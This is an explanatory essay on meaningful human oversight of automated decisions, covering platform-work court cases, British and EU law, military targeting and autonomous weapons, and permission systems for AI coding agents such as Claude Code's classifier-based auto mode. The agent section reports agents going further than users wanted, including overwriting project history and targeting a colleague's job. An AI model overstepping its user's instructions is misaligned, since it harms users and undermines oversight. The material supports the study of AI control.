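In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on cases that drivers had brought against Uber and its rival Ola. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), the court ordered Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. Drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated were less successful because the court accepted that Uber's staff had made those decisions.

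The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. Uber had notified the drivers that it was deactivating their accounts for fraud, and WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that there was no personal contact. Uber had a team that handled such cases, but the company could not show that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic. WageIndicator reports that drivers in the Ola case, decided the same day, had asked about a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". The court ordered Ola to disclose information about both.

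The appeal court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information that drivers needed to understand a decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber did not comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply.

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying, "These decisions should first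 have been reviewed by a human." Uber has appealed, and as of October there was no final court decision, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

According to Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, Uber says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them. If so, the harder question, which the appeal court faced in 2023, is whether those people make any difference. Hennis, who writes for a training company, suggests checking whether reviewers can reach a different outcome and sometimes do, whether they see why the system flagged the person, and whether they have the time, training and standing to disagree. The reviewer has to work for the organisation that takes the decision, so an employer can't meet these conditions by buying a well-documented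 product.

### The British rules since February 2026

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was produced by profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics.

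The act also makes it easier to automate decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a change from banning automated decisions, with exceptions, to permitting them with safeguards. Strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For most other significant decisions, an organisation may let a program decide if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

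These safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so a claimant whose file an official has really considered can't use them, though she may have other rights of appeal. An agency can in effect choose whether a person reviews a case before the decision or after it, and review afterwards helps only people who complain.

*Meaningful human involvement*, by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, applies the test to recruitment. Recruiters must review every candidate, including those with low scores, and helping to design the scoring model does not count as meaningful involvement. If a program ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads only the top 50 applications, the program alone has rejected the other 950 people.

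The act sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who could have intervened but never looked at the decision would apparently satisfy this wording. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, issue regulations defining what counts as meaningful involvement in other kinds of cases.

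The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". In *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, explains the committee's reasoning that a reviewer should know enough, and be independent enough, to reach an objective view not simply shaped by the system's output. This is difficult if the reviewer sees the score first. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

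The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence of systems that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It also objected that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their products, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm. It asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

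### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The GDPR and the British act regulate decisions, while the EU's AI Act regulates the systems that help to make them. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to understand a system's limits, spot malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

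Article 26 also requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The part of Article 14 about automation bias is probably the weakest, since there is little medical evidence that training helps people resist this bias. The article also doesn't set a target for how many errors an overseer should catch. A developer could supply clear instructions and a working override, and an agency could train its staff, without anyone measuring whether the staff stop wrong decisions.

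These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

### A caseworker with 60 files a day

A benefits agency might use a program that gives each claimant a risk score from 0 to 100 and recommends stopping payments to anyone who scores above 80. If a caseworker had to confirm or reject 60 of these recommendations a day, and had six hours left after meetings and breaks, she would have six minutes per file.

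Suppose the program is wrong about one in ten flagged claimants, so six of the day's 60 recommendations are mistakes. One of them concerns a cleaner whose employer reported the same wages twice, so her income appears to have doubled and she scores 87. A caseworker could find the mistake in about 20 minutes by comparing the payslips and phoning the employer. For simplicity, assume that a full check like this always finds an error.

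| How the caseworker uses her time | Hours needed | Mistakes found | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully checks 18 random files and approves the rest | 6 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Looks at all 60 for three minutes each, then fully checks the nine most doubtful | 6 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Fully checks all 60 | 20 | 6 | 0 |

The second row shows what happens if her quick look is quite good, so that mistakes are three times as common among the nine files she picks as among all 60. She still misses more than half of the mistakes. Checking every file would take another 14 hours, which she cannot gain by being more careful. The agency would need more than three caseworkers for the same files, or a program that flagged far fewer people.

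She also has to see the right information. A screen that shows only "87, high risk" gives her no reason to suspect the wages. If it shows that reported income doubled in March and links to both employer records, she might notice the matching amounts within her three minutes. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Amnesty International found that the tax officials who reviewed high-risk applications were not told why the program had scored them as risky.

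The caseworker's authority must include keeping the payment going while she checks. *De la pantomime du contrôle humain* (Guillaud, 2026) retells an incident that researcher Antonio Aloisi saw at an overbooked airport gate, where the staff lacked such authority. The two free seats went to the first two people on the waiting list, regardless of the others' circumstances. The staff could talk to the passengers but could hardly depart from the procedure, and Aloisi described them as spokespeople for the algorithm.

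Agreeing with the program also protects the official, which is easier to overlook. If the caseworker rejects a recommendation and the claimant turns out to have cheated, the file will show that she overruled a warning, but if she wrongly stops the cleaner's payments, it will show that she followed the system. Even an official who thinks both errors are equally likely therefore has a personal reason to agree. An agency could reduce this pressure by requiring the same short explanation for a confirmation as for a rejection, and by auditing both.

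### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Ben Green's 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. Green argues that all of them rely on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, and that most of the evidence suggests they can't. He also thinks such policies can do harm, because promising a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial program.

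In an experiment published in 2019, Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Some participants saw a risk score, but their predictions were less accurate than the score alone, and they couldn't reliably judge their own accuracy or the score's. The score also raised their predictions of risk for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. The participants were not judges and their predictions didn't affect real defendants, but judges also have no direct way to see whether a particular score is wrong.

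Records from real agencies are more mixed. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. At that rate, the caseworker with 60 files would reject about one recommendation every three days. The low rate suggests that clerks were rubber-stamping the program's decisions, but it isn't proof, because nobody knows how many of the categories were wrong.

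After a 2011 reform in Kentucky, the recommended default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores was release without money bail, but judges could depart from it. The economist Alex Albright found that they did so more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. The judges did not simply approve the program's recommendations, but their independence made some decisions less fair.

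The most encouraging results come from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about possible child neglect see a risk score from a computer program and decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the program show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. A later study of the same agency estimated that the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated was 9% with staff deciding, and would have been 20% if the program had decided alone.

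The call workers had information that the program lacked, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. That may explain why they did better than Green and Chen's participants, who saw only a short summary of each defendant. The tasks and places differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the call workers' results are evidence that people can sometimes correct a program.

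### Asking agencies for proof

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting a program, an agency would have to justify using any program for the decision in question and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review this justification and could refuse permission. The agency could not rely on caseworkers as a safeguard if the evidence showed that they couldn't catch the program's mistakes.

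Hennis's suggestion that reviewers should overrule the system reasonably often is easier to check, but it can mislead. What matters is which recommendations they overturn:

net errors corrected = wrong recommendations overturned − right recommendations overturned

Of the caseworker's 60 recommendations, six are wrong. If she overturns three of the wrong ones and four of the right ones, her seven disagreements look like independent judgment, but they leave seven errors instead of six. A colleague who overturns only three, all of them wrong, looks more passive but leaves three errors. An agency might also weight the errors differently, since wrongly stopping a poor family's income usually does more harm than paying someone for another week.

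To find these numbers, the agency could ask experienced staff to recheck a random sample of files, including confirmed ones, without seeing the score or the first decision. This would cost money, and the figures would still miss fraud that nobody discovers. It would also be fair to test the officials' unaided decisions the same way. If those are worse, demanding proof only from the new arrangement could leave claimants with the less accurate one.

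### Someone who can listen

A test of one caseworker can miss problems in the organisation around her. A relational account of oversight therefore covers how the reviewer, her managers, the software's supplier and the people she decides about deal with one another. Two caseworkers might have the same screen and the same formal powers, but one has a manager who defends her overrides and claimants who can phone her, while the other has neither. Crick similarly argues that the operator is only one of the humans whose agency matters. The claimant needs to know that a program was involved, understand its part in her case, and have an effective way to complain.

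This helps explain why the lack of personal contact mattered in the Uber case. A driver may know why his journeys looked suspicious, but a reviewer who never speaks to him has to rely on what the system recorded. Somebody still has to be answerable for the cleaner's payments, however, and if oversight belongs to a web of relationships, as this account holds, each party can blame another when it fails. The tracing condition was meant to solve this problem.

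Human review may also be worth having even if it corrects few errors and the official predicts fraud no better than the program does. The cleaner can explain what happened to a person who has to consider her account and answer it. She may accept a refusal more readily from someone who has heard her, and she can hold that person to account if the reasons are bad.

Verfassungsblog (2025) asks whether a human's mere presence has this legitimating effect or is largely symbolic. The airport staff could listen to the passengers, but nothing the passengers told them could change who got the seats. This suggests that a hearing is worth little unless the official can act on what she hears.

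Hearings held after a decision depend on people asking for them. If an agency wrongly stops six claimants' payments each working day and only one in ten appeals, it will hear about roughly three cases a week. A claimant may be too busy looking for rent money to write a letter, or may assume that the computer has information she doesn't. Regular checks of decisions that nobody has appealed would give the agency a chance to find these cases.

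## Military targeting and the demand for human judgment

Nobody can undo a strike on the wrong house, whereas a benefits agency that wrongly stops a cleaner's payments can restore them and pay the arrears. Governments broadly agree that people must remain responsible for the use of force, but they disagree about what those people have to do. The answer matters more now that software helps find targets as well as guide weapons.

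### From sensor data to a strike

The kill chain is the military's term for the steps that lead to an attack. Analysts or software combine data from drones, satellites and intercepted calls to identify and locate people and objects. Someone picks out possible targets and judges whether an attack would be lawful and who else it might hurt. A commander then decides whether to strike and with which weapon.

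A person can stand at several points in this chain.

| What the person does | What she decides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the rules | What a weapon may attack, where and for how long | A school bus drives into the area |
| Approves a target list | Whether each name or place belongs on it | The target moves, or his family comes home |
| Approves each strike | Whether to fire now | The screen shows too little, or she has seconds to decide |
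| Aborts a strike | Whether to call it off | The enemy jams the radio link |

An officer who decides on a strike later can know more about the people at the target, but she has less time to think. An officer who spends a day planning a night attack on an empty bridge may control the result better than one who has ten seconds for each of 40 strikes.

The US Department of Defense classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects targets itself, but a person monitors it and can stop it.

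A weapon's category also depends on how an army uses it. Anduril's Altius drone can recognise and track targets by itself, and the company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still had to decide whether to attack. An army could remove that requirement by changing its policy, without buying a new drone.

Approval can also go out of date. Just Security imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered. If the tanks can drive at 30 kilometres per hour in any direction, then at launch they could already be anywhere in a circle with this area:

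π × (speed × delay)² = π × (30 × 1/3)² ≈ 314 km²

That area is about the size of Malta, and the circle keeps growing while the swarm is in the air. The commander approved an attack on a group that somebody had seen, but the swarm would now choose among whatever tanks it found. If the swarm took off five minutes after the sighting, the circle would cover about 20 square kilometres at launch. A limit on how old a sighting may be would therefore give her more control than a second signature at launch.

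### What "appropriate" and "meaningful" allow

The American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the department issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 paper in which the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation.

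Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the phrase recognises the value of human judgment, but criticises the department for repeating it without clarifying it. Campaigners and many states prefer "meaningful human control", which the advocacy group Article 36 introduced. Most of them use it to mean that a person must know enough about a particular attack, and have enough influence over it, for their role to be more than a formality.

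The Israeli Harpy, a drone dating from the early 1990s that detects and destroys enemy radars, shows how the two wordings can lead to different answers. Suppose a commander sends one into an area where she has good reason to believe that every radar is military. Under the American wording, she may have exercised enough judgment when she chose the area and the time. Someone who wants meaningful control over each attack would ask whether she knew what was next to the radar the Harpy eventually hit, and she would not have known if an ambulance had stopped there.

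Allies don't all use the same standard either. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists three different policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners, so officers planning the same operation could disagree about whether its targeting met the standard.

The American directive may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June 2026 that it be updated within 90 days, by 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

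In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add detail about what it requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its selection of targets. Those records could matter as much as the ability to intervene, because an investigator could use them to find out why a weapon selected a target. The draft would forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but not its use in nuclear targeting.

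### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has been preparing a draft agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A program that proposes names for an officer to approve would probably not fit this description, even if the officer looks at them only briefly.

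In a working paper submitted to the talks and published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), several states support banning some autonomous weapons and restricting others. They also note growing agreement on a third wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This compromise includes the word each side prefers, but the meaning of both words remains unsettled. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that neither word creates a new legal standard or requires constant direct control of a weapon.

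By August 2026 more than 70 states, including 66 of the treaty's parties (just over half), had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). But the parties make decisions by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. ThePrint reports that the United States and Russia are among those that oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough.

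The week-long conference that was supposed to decide the next step ended on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed formal negotiations on autonomous weapons, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted them to begin that year. Russia blocked them, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The laws of war still apply in the meantime, but states can keep fielding autonomous weapons under their own definitions of human control.

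### Twenty seconds for each name

The best-known account of people hurriedly approving targets in war is about a program called Lavender. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews about it with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

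One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man. He said he added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

According to the officers, the army had checked a sample and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Some of them were reportedly people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once been his. Confirming that the target was a man would catch the error if the militant's wife now had the phone, but not if his brother did. The officer's answer about the brother would be the same whether or not he was a fighter, so the check would fail the tracking condition on the most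 important fact.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts examined each target and verified that it was lawful to attack.

These accounts conflict about how much the officers checked, and outsiders cannot easily settle the question. The six officers were anonymous, and their experience may not represent every unit or every month of the war. The army has a strong interest in denying careless targeting. Whether Lavender counts as AI or as a database matters less than it seems, because officers can follow a database just as uncritically. Like benefits officials with too many files, they could have had full authority to reject a name but hardly any basis for doing so. Records of how long they kept each file open, what they looked at and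 how many names they rejected would be much better evidence than these accounts.

### AI-supported targeting in 2026

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon also pushed to use AI-powered systems in Venezuela and Iran. In the Iran war, according to Just Security, AI automated or advised on steps before and after soldiers aimed and fired weapons. Directive 3000.09 fits such systems poorly because its rules are about weapons, and most of these systems only help people decide what to attack.

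*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, therefore proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a separate weapon system. Tests and reviews could then cover the program that suggests a house as well as the missile that hits it. It would be hard to decide where such a system begins, since a map or a translation program can also influence the choice of target, but an accurate missile gives little protection if a program chose the wrong house.

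Existing rules also depend on people to apply them. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In a congressional watchdog's report that October, officials said that AI weapons projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Empty posts make it less likely that someone will notice an unsafe weapon, though they don't prove that any weapon is unsafe.

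### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and its supplier Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over who should set limits on military AI. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The courts have split over this. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic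 asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports the company's request for a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

In his June memorandum, Trump takes the same position the government took in court. He orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the memorandum as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum itself refers to companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and it allows waivers of up to a year.

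Both sides could say they were defending human control. In the government's view, control belongs to commanders who answer to an elected president, and a private company should not be able to interrupt a lawful mission. Anthropic wanted to keep people involved in decisions to kill, but its limits would also have given a supplier power over what those commanders could do.

A supplier's contract might forbid the use of its model in any attack that a person hasn't approved. If a ship's crew used the model to tell attacking drones from civilian aircraft and 50 drones arrived together, they might not be able to approve each shot in time, and the navy could fairly complain that a company's rule had endangered its sailors. But if a government ordered the use of the same model to hunt suspects in a city with nobody approving the strikes, the supplier's refusal might be the only thing keeping a person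 involved in the decisions.

The dispute also mixes a supplier's power to secretly alter its model during a war with its power to refuse to sell the model for certain uses. A supplier that can make secret changes is a danger to the army that relies on it, whatever its motives. But if the supplier announces beforehand which uses it refuses, the army is free to buy another model. A contract could in principle take away Anthropic's power to make secret changes and still let it refuse uses, although the government rejected both powers.

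Taking control away from suppliers has a drawback, because they often know the most about a model's weak points. If the military wants to decide alone, someone in its ranks needs to understand those weak points too. Otherwise commanders will be responsible for using a model whose weak points only its developers understand, which the tracing condition is meant to prevent.

### The case for relying on machines

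Supporters of autonomous weapons often start by arguing that human approval can be too slow. A missile that travels at 300 metres per second and comes over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship will arrive in about 83 seconds. If ten come at once, an officer who takes 20 seconds to approve each interception needs 200 seconds. That delay can be far too long to save the ship, even though 20 seconds was far too short to judge whether a man in Gaza was a militant.

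Jamming is another reason militaries want weapons that can act without human approval, since an operator can't approve a strike if the enemy has cut the radio link. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without a link, according to Just Security. Cost matters too, because an army with thousands of drones in the air would struggle to give each one a trained operator. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the new command to begin operating by October 2027 and to provide cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers.

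Supporters also argue that machines could make fewer mistakes under stress. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that because a robot need not fear for its life, it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. One of the officers who described Lavender said "The machine did it coldly" and that he trusted a statistical process more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

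The *Vincennes* case is good evidence that people misread correct data, but recording altitude correctly is much easier for a computer than telling a combatant from a frightened teenager. A machine's lack of emotion also helps only if the target is right, and it can make a mistaken killing easier.

### The case against

Some opponents would object to autonomous weapons even if they were more accurate. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a person should decide whether to take a human life, because a machine cannot understand what taking a life means. On this view, a machine that kills someone because he matches a pattern treats him as an object, even if he is a lawful target. Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that a man killed by an artillery shell gets no individual consideration either. That reply seriously weakens the claim that war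 now respects each victim's dignity, but it gives little reason to make killing more impersonal.

Other opponents are mainly concerned about accountability. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that people can be meaningfully responsible for weapons only if they have meaningful control over them. A state could declare the commander responsible for whatever a swarm does after launch. That might make her more careful about launching it, but it could also make her a moral crumple zone, blamed for actions she had little control over.

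Escalation is a danger even when each machine works as intended. If two countries' systems respond to each other within seconds, a false alarm could become an exchange of fire before either government knows about it. In 1983, when a Soviet warning system indicated incoming American missiles, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. He doubted the warning for reasons that nobody had programmed into the system, and he had enough time to act on his doubts.

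These objections are reasons to put people at different points in the kill chain. Respect for dignity seems to require that someone decide on each killing, while accountability may require only a commander who understood the weapon and limited where it could go. To reduce errors, an army should put people wherever tests show that they catch the most mistakes. The dignity objection hardly applies to shooting down a missile, which has nobody on board, and the case for automation is strong because there is little time for a person to decide. The objection does apply to attacking a suspect at home, and there is usually time to find out more about him first.

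Even missile defence can kill people by mistake. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had little time to question the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

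## AI agents that ask for permission

AI agent users can usually take as long as they like over each permission request, unlike the crew of the Patriot battery, who had only moments to judge one aircraft. But a user may get hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless.

An agent is an AI system that can use tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a computer's command line. It works in a loop. The model picks an action, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to pick the next action. To find out why a website is slow, an agent might read forty files, run a test, change a line of code and run the test again. A permission system in this loop holds back an action until a person or a program approves it.

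The same agent can draft a birthday message and then delete a company's customer database, so it makes more sense to classify its actions as low-stakes or high-stakes than the product itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale for harm done by Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's own machine scores 0 because it is reversible. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

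### From asking every time to running unattended

By default, Claude Code originally asked for permission before every command and file change. Anthropic concedes in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this stops people from starting a large task and walking away.

A user can instead allow a whole class of actions, such as running a program that tidies the layout of code. Some classes are much broader than they look. A rule that allows any Python script allows almost anything, because a script can delete files or send them to a stranger. She can also confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage, but she then has to do extra setup for each new thing the agent needs to reach. Or she can turn the prompts off and let the agent run unattended.

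In March 2026 Anthropic added an auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, approves actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent may read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since the user can review the edits and restore earlier versions. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which compares them with what the user asked for. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to persuade it to approve an action it should block. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent must stop and ask the user.

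The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its capabilities. For example, the same model can be set to wait for a user's approval at every step or to work all night without asking. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual subscribers and teams, so a program now approves the agent's actions for new users on those plans unless they choose to do it themselves.

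### How people use the prompts

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe.

The same source reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single actions. It also reports that about 62% of users have turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

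People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's study, reposted as CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, which reflects a move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". The gradual change suggests growing trust, but The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another repost, notes that users had to approve every action by default, so some may just be changing the settings to suit their preferences as they learn what the agent can do.

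Interrupting an agent works well when it is going about a task the wrong way, because the user can watch for a few minutes and redirect it. But the user can't interrupt in time to stop a single command that wipes a database in a second.

Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It missed only six that testers refused, so the two together would have stopped 943 if the testers had behaved the same way when working alongside it.

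The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment, and a developer might guard her own company's data more carefully. But the test environment can't easily explain the decline, because the code was just as unimportant to them at the start.

Anthropic's engineers tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses they examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated that request as consent to overwrite the project's history.

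### Two harmful commands a day

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This can make sense despite the experiment's results if the reviews are few and careful.

Suppose an agent asks its user for permission 200 times a day and 1% of the actions are harmful, which makes two a day. Suppose also that she does as well as the testers, catching 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the other 150. Her average is then:

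(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%

Over 20 working days she faces 40 harmful actions, stops about three and approves about 37.

The agent could instead ask only before actions that nobody can undo. Say there are ten of these a day, and one of the day's two harmful actions is among them. The table shows how many harmful actions get through in 20 days, assuming five minutes of proper checking catches 80% of them.

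| What she checks | Time per day | Share caught | Permanent harms missed | Reversible harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200, for 30 seconds each | 1 h 40 min | 8% | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Only the ten, for 30 seconds each | 5 min | 17% | 16.6 | 20 |
| Only the ten, for five minutes each | 50 min | 80% | 4 | 20 |
| All 200, for five minutes each | 16 h 40 min | 80% | 4 | 4 |

Cutting the number of prompts does little by itself, as the second row shows. The improvement comes from spending some of the saved time on the remaining prompts. She also has more reason to look, because one prompt in ten is now harmful instead of one in a hundred. But the prompt has to include the facts she needs, such as which database the agent wants to delete, who else uses it and whether a backup exists.

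The drawback, shown in the last column, is that all 20 reversible mistakes now happen, and someone has to notice them in time to undo them. For example, a deleted file can be recovered only until the backup expires.

Sorting actions by whether they can be undone is also hard. A birthday message can't be unsent, but the worst result is probably embarrassment, so the rule has to consider severity too. The risk can also depend on a command's target. Sending code to a company's private repository is routine, but using the same command to send it to a public one is a leak, so Anthropic's classifier now checks the destination. In another case from Anthropic's records, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared computer. The agent tried to delete the task with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

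### An assistant without a fixed job

Programmers at least work where many actions leave a record and earlier versions are kept. Companies also want to sell assistants that manage a person's calendar, correspondence and purchases. In *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) try to apply to these assistants the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed for engineers.

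The boundaries of use are hard to set for AI agents. A carmaker can list the roads and weather its system can handle, but no such list exists for an assistant that buys plane tickets, arranges visas and chooses presents for colleagues. It isn't clear who should write one or decide which duties the assistant has in each setting.

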